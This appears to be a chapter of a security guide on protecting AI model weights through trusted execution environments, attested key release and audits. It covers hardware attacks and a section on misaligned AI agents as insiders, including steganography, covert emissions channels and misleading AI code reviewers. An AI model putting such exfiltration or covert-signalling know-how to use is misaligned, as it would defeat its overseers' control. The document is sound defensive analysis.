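Workload identity still prevents someone with a stolen engineer's password, or another team's job on the same cluster, from obtaining the key. An owner who trusts the few people with host root may reasonably choose it and spend their effort on monitoring those people.

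Attested release resists host root only if all of the following hold:

- The processor keeps the TEE's memory hidden from the host.
- The GPU does the same, and the traffic between them is unreadable.
- Nobody can forge the hardware's evidence.
- The approved program has no flaw or function that lets the weights out.

Reviewers and custodians can check the last condition themselves. For the others, the owner depends on chip makers and outside researchers who test their products.

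### What NVIDIA's confidential mode hides

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, examined confidential mode on an NVIDIA H100 attached to an AMD server. They write that in ordinary mode, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's memory and the control registers that hold its settings. This confirms the host-root result for the two simpler designs, because an administrator could read the weights from the GPU even if the job kept them out of main memory.

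In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks that access. Gu and colleagues tested it with a program that read the whole 16 MB register space from the host, about 4.2 million locations. About 333,000 locations (7.94 per cent) returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. NVIDIA does not document what most of these registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why those 1,042 stay readable.

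They then traced six kinds of traffic between the processor and the GPU. Where they could inspect the contents, NVIDIA's software encrypted or signed them, but it left some of the surrounding information open:

- The headers of the command queue are in plaintext. An administrator can follow the GPU's activity, and by changing the queue's pointers may be able to reorder, repeat or skip commands.
- Large transfers to the GPU's control processor take visibly longer than small ones, so timing gives away their size.
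- The signals that report the end of a memory-erasing job are unprotected, so an administrator could tamper with them.

None of these findings exposes weights directly. However, the traffic that carries weights is handled by CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source computing software, which Gu and colleagues could only observe from outside. They saw CUDA fetch encryption keys and infer that it encrypts the weights in transit, but they mark this path as unknown in their summary. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, and their paper does not include a reply.

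Their tests used one GPU. On this generation of GPUs, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic to the processor but, for speed, leaves the links between GPUs unencrypted. Someone who could tap those links might read whatever crosses them, so the server's owner should treat them as a place where plaintext exists. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts them.

The GPU's protection also depends on the processor's, because the virtual machine in the processor's TEE configures the GPU and holds the session keys. Whoever breaks into that virtual machine controls both. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications since 2022 on flaws in AMD's and Intel's technologies for such virtual machines, six of them from 2025 or 2026. Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-only attack to defeat the integrity protection of AMD's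 SEV-SNP. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which recovered model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory.

Manufacturers fix many such flaws with firmware updates, so the firmware condition in a release policy is part of the defence against host root.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

Firmware cannot fix the attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025. Server processors encrypt a TEE's main memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. Someone who can watch the memory traffic can recognise repeated values and, with enough preparation, work out secrets from them. AES-GCM avoids this repetition by using nonces. Intel's earlier enclaves on personal computers had stronger memory encryption and protection against replayed data, but for at most 512 MB. Intel gave up both when it moved to as much as 1 TB on servers.

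*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack on current servers using a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. The device's second-hand parts cost under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and a modified operating system kernel. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and about 15 according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

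Chuang and colleagues attacked a fully updated Intel server and extracted a key that attestation depends on. With it they could sign evidence for any software on any processor. According to the forum post, evidence they produced with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. They also recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from software on the host but not from a device on the memory bus.

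They also passed NVIDIA's check without attacking a GPU, by presenting evidence from a GPU in another computer as their own while their workload ran unprotected. In the release sequence, the approved program confirms that the evidence comes from the GPU it is using. Once the processor's evidence is forged, the approved program isn't running, so nothing confirms where the GPU evidence came from.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that two attacks on the older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, had appeared weeks earlier. WireTap also used equipment costing under $1,000, and Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers.

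AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for these attacks because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel takes the same position, according to the forum post. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in processors already sold. CyberInsider reported that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA were all evaluating mitigations, but AMD's bulletin contradicts this.

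The encryption worked as designed, but the vendors' assumption about physical access did not hold. They expect the machine's operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, while many customers use TEEs because they do not trust the operator. An AI company that runs its models in its own guarded building comes close to meeting this assumption, although its own technicians can still reach the hardware. A provider that sends encrypted weights to a customer's machines has no such protection, because the customer can open the server.

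### What forged evidence changes in a release policy

An insider could use TEE.fail without physical access to the company's servers, because a policy that accepts any genuine Intel processor with current firmware also accepts one the insider bought privately. With root on the cluster, the insider could copy the encrypted weights, present forged evidence based on that processor's key and receive the data key. The sample policy for an inference server, with its condition "Intel TDX, with a valid and unrevoked certificate chain", would allow this.

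The owner can close this gap by listing approved processors individually. Each processor has its own certificate, so the policy can require that the evidence come from a chip in the owner's datacentre. Chuang and colleagues describe this check and a weaker one that the machine is in a known cloud facility, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting both. For 4,000 servers with two processors each, the list has at most 8,000 entries. Replacing a processor changes the list, and adding an entry should require the same quorum as adding a measurement.

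Cloud customers often cannot keep such a list, because the provider decides which physical server runs their virtual machine. They can ask for dedicated servers or rely on the provider's statement about location, which means trusting the provider's staff again.

With the list in place, the attacker needs a listed server, time alone with it and control of its kernel. If a company separates physical access from administration, a technician would have to conspire with an administrator. But this separation is easy to lose, because a technician who can restart a server from their own disk controls its kernel without an administrator's help.

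To guard against a lone technician, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires two authorised people to be present at all times wherever protected systems are kept, and a cleared employee to escort every visitor, including the hardware vendor's engineers. The owner can also add a rule to the release policy that when anyone opens a server, one custodian removes its processors from the list, and a quorum restores them after two people have inspected the machine.

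Encrypting each training server's file with its own data key also limits what an attacker can get from one compromised server. It does not help if the compromised server is an inference server that holds the whole model.

Even a perfect processor list does not protect a server from physical attack. Chuang and colleagues also extracted an application's private key directly from a running enclave, without forging anything. A data key in a TEE's memory could be vulnerable in the same way, which is another reason for the program to erase it after loading.

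### Weights inside the GPU

The same question arises for the GPU's own memory, where the weights stay in plaintext for months. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue in *CloakLM* that confidential computing leaves them exposed there because it controls who may read the memory but does not encrypt the contents. An attacker who probed the hardware or bypassed the firmware could still recover the weights.

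Gu and colleagues confirm that code and data have to be unencrypted in the GPU's memory. But this memory sits inside the chip's package, with no socket where an attacker could insert a device. Reading it physically requires opening the package, which Gu and colleagues call technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA does not promise protection against such attacks. The risk is therefore real from an attacker with a laboratory and spare GPUs, but remote from a technician with only hand tools.

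The experiments in *CloakLM* do not strengthen the case, because Jain and colleagues attacked ordinary model serving on L40S GPUs, without confidential mode. They used a memory dump and an emulated device that records traffic between processor and GPU. Confidential mode is designed to block both attacks by refusing the host's reads and encrypting the traffic. The results show how easily weights leak from a GPU without it.

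The proposed defence, CloakLM, scrambles the data's layout instead of encrypting the data. It loads the layers in random order, scatters each tensor over non-adjacent 2 MB blocks and fills idle capacity on the link with meaningless traffic. The researchers rebuilt 11 GB of an unprotected model from a memory dump in about eight hours. When the model was protected by CloakLM, they could not rebuild even 64 MB in the same time. That amount of data fills 32 blocks, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders.

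That number applies to an attacker who tries orders blindly. Blocks from the same weight table may be statistically similar, which could help an attacker put them in order. An attacker with a published base model could also match a fine-tuned version against it block by block. The paper tests neither approach. The meaningless traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over eight minutes, which is still quick for a theft.

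CloakLM also trusts the host. Someone with host root can read the table that records where each block went, so the method doesn't change the host-root row. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their aim as making attacks harder. Scrambling took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, so the method may be a low-overhead addition for an owner who trusts the host but not the neighbouring machines.

Thiergart and colleagues see a larger gap in the accelerators. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE. The SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that itself blocks access from the host, runs only signed code, and protects its computing cores and memory against tampering, for instance by erasing its data. Its boundary would remain trustworthy after an attack on the server's main memory.

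Chip designers must include these features before manufacturing starts, and the draft lists as an open question whether suitable hardware will arrive in time. Buyers can already follow one of its recommendations by testing a sample of each delivery. The test should confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that the attestation evidence verifies and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

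### Researchers who have to run new code

A researcher with a shell inside the job defeats all three designs, even with better hardware. Suppose the approved image contains Python and a command line. The image passes attestation, and the broker releases the key. The measurement covers the Python interpreter but not what the researcher types into it afterwards, which can include a command to copy the weights.

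Removing the shell is easy for inference, where nobody needs one. But researchers who fine-tune a model, debug its training or study its internals constantly write new code, and much of that code needs access to the weights. There are three main ways to handle this, and each makes some research slower or impossible.

The SL5 draft allows only signed code in its weight enclaves, and reviewing that code can take more time than expected. If 50 researchers each make ten small changes a day and each change takes 15 minutes to review, the reviews take 125 hours a day, or about 16 full-time reviewers. Requiring two reviewers per change doubles that. A researcher who waits two hours for each approval can try about four ideas in a working day.

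The draft reduces the burden by keeping most experiments out of the enclave. Researchers can prototype quickly on a less sensitive model in the surrounding network, using code that has not been through full human review, and then submit the finished program to the enclave. This works for methods that behave the same way at every model size. A fault that appears only in the largest model has to be debugged inside the enclave, where each test requires a signed program.

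With a narrow interface, the researcher sends a request, such as a prompt with instructions to switch off certain parts of the network, and receives a few numbers. This suits evaluation and repeated experiments. It fails when researchers have a question the designers did not foresee, because supporting it means changing the approved image and asking the custodians again.

The researcher's code runs freely, but hardware limits how much data can leave. How much this hinders the researcher depends on the work. A record of the training error at each of 100,000 steps, at four bytes a step, takes up 400 kilobytes, exactly an hour's allowance under RAND's SL3 example. Activations are much larger. If each layer of a model passes on 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, one layer produces 20 kilobytes per token, so the same allowance covers 20 tokens.

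Interpretability researchers often collect activations for millions of tokens to train a second network that sorts them into recognisable features. Under such a limit, they have to train it inside the enclave. The second network may have to stay there too. One with 100,000 features would have at least a billion weights, or two gigabytes, and would take about a week to export even if it used RAND's whole SL4 allowance for a two-terabyte model.

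Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to use less of the allowance, such as combining results before export and removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They also suggest that a protected model could send out only a high-level plan for less capable models outside to carry out. The draft does not estimate how much any of its rules would slow research.

Outbound limits can slow the export of the weights, which are large, but they do not protect the 32-byte data key. An allowance of 400 kilobytes an hour is enough to send the key out 12,500 times each hour. A researcher who could read the key and had a copy of the encrypted file elsewhere would not need to export the weights. A separate program should therefore decrypt the weights and erase the key before any of the researcher's code starts.

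The limits also do little against imitation. The SL4 allowance for a two-terabyte model amounts to about 25 billion tokens of text a year, which someone could use to train another model to behave similarly. The copy would probably be worse than the original, but a company may still consider the loss serious, so the draft lists model outputs among the assets to protect.

Some researchers will still need direct access, and the draft relies on vetting, close monitoring and dual authorization for them. It concedes that private companies cannot vet staff as thoroughly as governments do, and that companies may need government help against the attackers it covers.

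### Permitted operations that leak in combination

Signing programs individually does not prevent what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an attacker combines approved operations, each harmless on its own, into a sequence that exports the weights. An inference program might need one operation that copies numbers within protected memory and another that encrypts a result and passes it to the host. If a compromised host can choose the order and the memory locations, it can have part of the weights copied to where a result belongs and then request the result.

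Every signature in that sequence is valid, and the measurement has not changed. A design in which a small trusted loader takes its instructions from an untrusted server must handle the same problem. Reviewing every possible sequence is impractical because 50 approved operations allow more than 312 million sequences of five.

The draft names two possible defences. In one, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations arrive in an approved order. *Ascend-CC*, a 2024 research design, works this way and also keeps the main processor outside the trusted part of the system. In the other, engineers fuse many steps into one program, which keeps the intermediate values hidden from the host, and verify that program as a unit. An owner can do this without the chip maker's help, but it complicates the software, and verifiers still have to consider how fused programs combine.

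Both defences suit inference, which repeats nearly the same steps for every token, but they are a poor fit for interpretability research, where researchers want to vary the order of operations. The draft leaves open whether they are feasible for training, fine-tuning, interpretability or even inference. Until that is settled, the limit on outbound data is the main backstop, because weights leaked by a clever sequence of operations still have to leave through the same narrow link.

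### AI systems as insiders

The SL5 draft counts misaligned AI models as insiders but does not yet include measures aimed specifically at them. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences against states to cover much of this threat.

An AI agent's place in the insider table depends on its permissions. An agent that maintains the servers has host root, and one that writes and runs experiments on the weights is in the same position as a researcher with a shell. The least obvious case is a model that can run code as a tool. If that code runs on the machine that holds the model's own weights, the model has a shell inside its own job. The draft avoids this by using confined machines outside the weight enclaves, with limited privileges, to run any experiments that protected models write.

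Other parts of the draft relate to AI systems indirectly. It says owners should watch for steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking output, and notes that advanced models might be able to communicate covertly by varying a computer's electromagnetic emissions. Partly for that reason, it requires shielded racks for systems that process protected models. It also requires screening of all outside data because attackers can write inputs that mislead AI code reviewers, though it notes that no current method reliably detects a skilled attacker's material.

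That warning affects the approval rules that attested release depends on. If two reviewers of a new loader are instances of the same model, one deceptive comment in the code could mislead both, so they should count as one reviewer. An agent working through a custodian's account should not count as a custodian. Requiring the custodian to touch a physical token makes it harder for software on their laptop to cast the vote.

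## Judging a claim that weights are protected this way

A company using any of the three designs in the insider table could truthfully say that its weights are encrypted and that only authorised software can decrypt them. Customers, regulators and auditors therefore need to find out which insiders the system stops. An assessor should begin by rewriting the claim so that a test could prove it wrong. For example, "Nobody with root on a production inference server can read model A" is testable because it specifies a copy, a machine and an attacker, all of which are missing from "We protect our weights with industry-leading encryption".

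*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors test what a company has built as well as what it has written down. The documents still come first, because auditors use them to decide what to test.

### The documents to ask for

| Document | What it should contain | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Every copy of the weights, with the people who can read the file and the people who can obtain its key | A scan of the storage systems, including backups and old file versions |
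| Live policy | The rule now in force, exported from the key service | The version that the custodians signed |
| People who can change the rule | Names for each route: the policy, the reference values, image signing, the quorum settings and the cloud accounts above them | The permissions set in each system |
| Release log | Every key release and every rule change for, say, the last 90 days | The scheduler's record of which machines started and when |

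The assessor should watch someone export the live policy. A copy from the company's document system may be the version a design review approved a year ago, and engineers may have loosened the policy since.

A company with thousands of checkpoints may offer a sample of files instead of a full scan. If one file in a hundred is in plaintext, opening 60 random files gives only a 45 per cent chance of finding at least one plaintext file (1 − 0.99⁶⁰), and a 95 per cent chance takes about 300 files. A program that looks for readable file headers can check every file, so the sample is more useful for checking that program.

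The assessor uses the list of people to find the smallest group that could obtain the key by any one route. If three of five custodians must approve a policy change but one cloud administrator can switch that requirement off, the smallest group is one person.

An assessor needs to check the key-release log in both directions. For a few randomly chosen releases, the assessor finds the machine that received the key, the build that produced its measurement and the people who approved that build. For a few servers currently running the model, the assessor also looks for the matching release in the log. A server with no entry got its weights some other way, perhaps from a forgotten plaintext copy.

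### Tests the system should refuse

The tests need a dummy model, a file of known numbers encrypted under its own data key, so that a test that goes wrong exposes nothing valuable. If the production wrapping key wraps that data key, the wrapping key's live policy governs the tests. A broker with separate rules for each model will need an entry for the dummy, and the assessor should compare that entry line by line with the production entry.

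The unmodified program should obtain the key on the same machine before and after each test. Otherwise a refusal may only mean that the key service was down.

| Test | Pass | Failure, and what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Change one byte of the approved image and request the key | A refusal that names the measurement | The service releases the key. Anyone who can start a program on suitable hardware can decrypt the weights |
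| Start the approved image in debug mode | A refusal that names debug mode | The service releases the key. The host's administrator can look inside the program |
| Send an old, valid request again | A refusal that names the challenge | The service releases the key. Old evidence still works after the machine has changed |
| Use a server whose firmware the manufacturer has revoked | A refusal that names the firmware | The service releases the key. An attacker can use published flaws in the TEE |
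| Run the approved image on a genuine processor that the owner has not listed | A refusal that names the processor | The service releases the key. Evidence forged with a privately bought machine would probably work too |
| Have one custodian change the rule alone | The change stays pending and the other custodians get an alert | The change takes effect. One person can open the weights, whatever the other tests show |
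| Search the server's memory with host root while the dummy model runs | The search finds none of the known numbers | The search finds some. Against this insider, the system is no better than encrypted storage |

As with the owner's own tests, a refusal for the wrong reason is inconclusive. The test with one custodian has to cover every route to the key, including the list of reference values and any emergency accounts.

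A well-run cluster has no outdated servers, so the company can keep one spare machine on an old version to test whether the verifier rejects revoked firmware. The assessor should also ask when the verifier last fetched the manufacturer's revocation list, then block its connection to the manufacturer and see whether it starts refusing requests once its copy of the list expires.

For the memory search, the dummy weights can contain a random 16-byte marker, which will practically never occur by chance in two terabytes. The search should cover the GPU's memory as seen from the host, the swap space, crash files and local caches. The assessor then repeats the search with the protections switched off. If the marker still doesn't appear, the search tool is faulty and the first result is not evidence that the weights were protected.

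The memory search shows that software on the host cannot read the weights, but it does not rule out an attack by a technician who puts a device between a memory module and its socket. To test against stronger attackers, Gekker and colleagues suggest giving the testing team insider credentials, access to the building and knowledge of the system's internals. They warn that companies often restrict such teams or fail to fix what they find, and that no commercial service can fully imitate the best-resourced states. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence of protection against the insiders in the table, but only weak evidence for a claim of SL5.

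A pass also applies only to the machines tested, on the day of the test. In a fleet of 4,000 servers, a few may run a different configuration, and an updated loader next month will have a new measurement. Gekker and colleagues suggest continuous checks alongside periodic audits and point to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full time at every reactor site.

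The paper also notes a lack of studies on whether different assessors reach the same result, or whether companies that score well have fewer incidents. Until such studies exist, an assessor should publish the result of each test rather than a single overall grade. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits, and they disclose that wider auditing could expand its market. Independent reviewers checked the paper with that conflict in mind.

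### What Anthropic has published

Outsiders can't run these tests on an AI developer, but they can sort its public statements into measures that it has deployed, planned or only researched. Anthropic's documents contain the most material for this. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic describes how it protects the weights of models under ASL-3, its safeguards for models that could meaningfully help with threats such as biological weapons. It sets out its goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026), which it last updated on 19 October.

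| Measure | Status | What an assessor would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| A second employee approves requests for access to weights | Deployed | Does this cover changes to release policies and approved images? |
| Limits on the rate of outgoing data | Deployed | How long would the smallest quantized copy take to leave? |
| Cloud rules against writing weights outside approved storage | Deployed | Do they cover backups and research copies? |
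| Refusal of sensitive operations requested from outside approved networks | Deployed | What stops an insider who is on an approved network? |
| Inference systems in isolated environments | Planned for "the near future" | Who administers the hosts? |
| Stronger physical security in datacentres and stronger platform security | Goals added in October 2026, due by July 2027 | Do they apply to the cloud providers' buildings? |
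| Release of keys to a small attested loader | Research, as of June 2025 | Does it run in production, and on which accelerators? |

The Risk Report lists ten notable controls, and neither weight encryption nor attested key release is among them. The weights may still be encrypted, since Anthropic presents the list as a selection and redacted part of it to avoid helping attackers. But a reader cannot count a measure as deployed when the company has not claimed it.

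Second-person approval has the longest public history of these measures. Anthropic called two-party control necessary for securing advanced AI in an early policy post, *Frontier Model Security*. By May 2025, it was listing the control among the enhancements it had made for ASL-3. The company took some time to put the principle into practice, which is a reason not to assume that published designs are in use.

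In February this year, Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout model research and development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its roadmap. The study was a candidate for its ambitious security projects, but in April the company chose two others. One prototype tested how its work would run under extreme security. In May Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and by October it was planning to deploy isolated inference. Most of the effort had gone into measuring lost productivity, with physical security left for later.

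The other project, inference verification, checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. It would help detect a swapped or altered model, but it does not keep the weights secret.

Protecting the weights also does little to control who uses the model. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password for sending requests to a model. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took any weights. A release policy would not have prevented this, because approved servers were answering requests that looked valid.

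### Whether a cloud provider's staff are insiders

In its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the framework behind the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic promised to protect weights against most attackers. Habryka (2025), who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking this promise. His case has four steps:

1. The policy names corporate espionage teams among the attackers that the safeguards should stop.
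2. Anthropic serves its models from many ordinary datacentres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the weights are on machines there.
3. With a senior executive's support, a team at one of these companies could get unlimited physical access to such a machine, for instance by altering the access logs.
4. A competent team with that access could read the weights from memory.

Habryka complained that the written promise did not match the practice. He did not call the arrangement especially reckless, and he estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think such a theft worth the risk within a year.

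Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and has made no exceptions. He later told Habryka that a May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, answered the objection. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He thought "insider" naturally covers anyone with authorised access, including a partner's staff. He doubted that cloud companies have teams for stealing from their partners, and said his main worry about models at this level was small groups of terrorists.

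Habryka answered that nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way. He estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard, while he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights. But the policy defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and Habryka pointed out that datacentre executives have such access whether or not they are authorised to see the weights.

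Anthropic and Habryka disagree much more about what Anthropic promised than about how well the weights are protected. Anthropic's final answer was that the attack falls outside the standard, not that it would fail. Its June 2025 post supports Habryka on the facts, because Anthropic wrote there that it relied on its compute providers for datacentre and hypervisor security. Habryka's reading of the wording is more natural because the list names corporate espionage teams separately, but the text allows both readings.

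Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer text. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but has turned some other commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. That month's Risk Report again excludes sophisticated insiders and defines them by access to the systems, without stating whether a provider's staff count. An assessor can avoid the word "insider" by asking about the hypervisor administrator and the datacentre technician by job title, and by having the provider's staff attempt the memory search.

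The answer may also depend on the chip, so a claim that holds on one kind of accelerator may fail on another that runs the same model. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a blog post by elsiejang1 that surveys the hardware, reports that Anthropic uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips as well as NVIDIA GPUs. Of these, only NVIDIA's appeared to offer confidential computing on the chip itself. Gekker and colleagues do list Trainium as available TEE hardware, perhaps because they count Amazon's protection of the surrounding server.

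### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere

In May 2024 OpenAI published an essay that called for extending trusted computing from the main processor to AI accelerators, which elsiejang1 cites as its first category of secure infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI and Microsoft are working to bring confidential computing to production inference on Azure, and that Anthropic and Amazon are doing the same on AWS. They give no release rule, launch date or test result for either project, so both should be classed as planned.

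Google DeepMind tied the technology to a future level of risk. Version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, also from May 2024, listed TPUs with confidential computing as part of its highest security level, at which people would generally be unable to access the weights, even by working together. Seventeen months later, in October 2025, a Google representative told a workshop that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and that it might be added to the product plan if demand grew. Google's cloud did offer NVIDIA GPUs with confidential mode.

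The AI company Cohere sells something closer to a finished product, called Model Vault Encrypted. Its documentation page, *Security Model*, describes inference inside an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. The customer's software checks the attestation, then encrypts each prompt with a key that only the TEE can use. If someone has altered the code, the check fails and the software doesn't send the prompt. Cohere says that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read prompts or responses.

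The service protects the customer's data from the company that runs the model. Protecting weights uses much of the same machinery, but the model's owner checks the evidence before sending a key. Cohere makes no promise on this page about its weights. They must be inside the same TEE while the model runs, so the hardware probably hides them from the host too, but that doesn't show how stored copies are protected or who can obtain their key. A buyer who cares about weights, for example after fine-tuning a private model, should also ask for the inventory and the release policy.

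Cohere is unusually specific about the limits of its protection. It lists side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from signs such as timing), deep physical access, traffic patterns and shutdown by the operator as remaining risks. Its build pipeline is reproducible and open to inspection, but some firmware from the hardware and cloud vendors is not. An assessor can ask other vendors about each of these limits.

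### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities* ranks work that still needs doing, based on the opinions of more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society. They placed confidential computing fourth in importance and protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh, though neither is among the ten areas they considered most cost-effective. The ranking doesn't measure how many companies already protect their weights this way, but it would be odd if most of them did. Gekker and colleagues call the gap between demonstrations and production systems substantial, and attribute it partly to the difficulty of managing keys at scale and of investigating an incident without looking inside the TEE.

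The secure weight module, a device that does not exist yet, ranked eighth. It would store a model's weights and perform every computation on them inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, like an HSM with a built-in AI accelerator. In the proposed design, the weights go into write-once memory. Inputs, intermediate values and outputs have a separate area, and fixed pathways between the two prevent any weight from reaching it. An independent monitor checks that the chip performs only valid operations.

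A TEE on an ordinary server depends on dozens of components, any of which can expose the weights if it fails. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and only a small set of instructions for inference. An attacker would have less to exploit, and it might be possible to prove mathematically that the design never releases the weights, which is impractical for a general-purpose processor. The module would also not have the memory socket that the cheap attacks of 2025 used, and a compromised host would have far fewer ways to leak the weights by combining approved operations.

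The module would still need a release policy. The owner would check its attestation before sending the weights, somebody would have to hold the keys, and every firmware update would change the measurement and need approval. According to Gekker and colleagues, the hardware vendor manages the keys by default in today's TEEs, which may not suit an owner worried about state adversaries. The tests for replayed evidence and for rule changes by one person would therefore apply to the module too.

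Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates of 18 months to four years for tamper resistance against states, and estimate that the complete module is several years from production. They suggest keeping the slowdown below 10 per cent. The proposed module would mainly serve inference, so training and most interpretability research would still need current arrangements.

Even a perfectly secure module has to return answers, so an attacker could still train an imitation model on them. Returning only the most likely tokens or adding a little noise would slow the attacker down. Decades of cryptographic research established which operations an HSM can safely expose, but nobody has done the equivalent work for AI inference.
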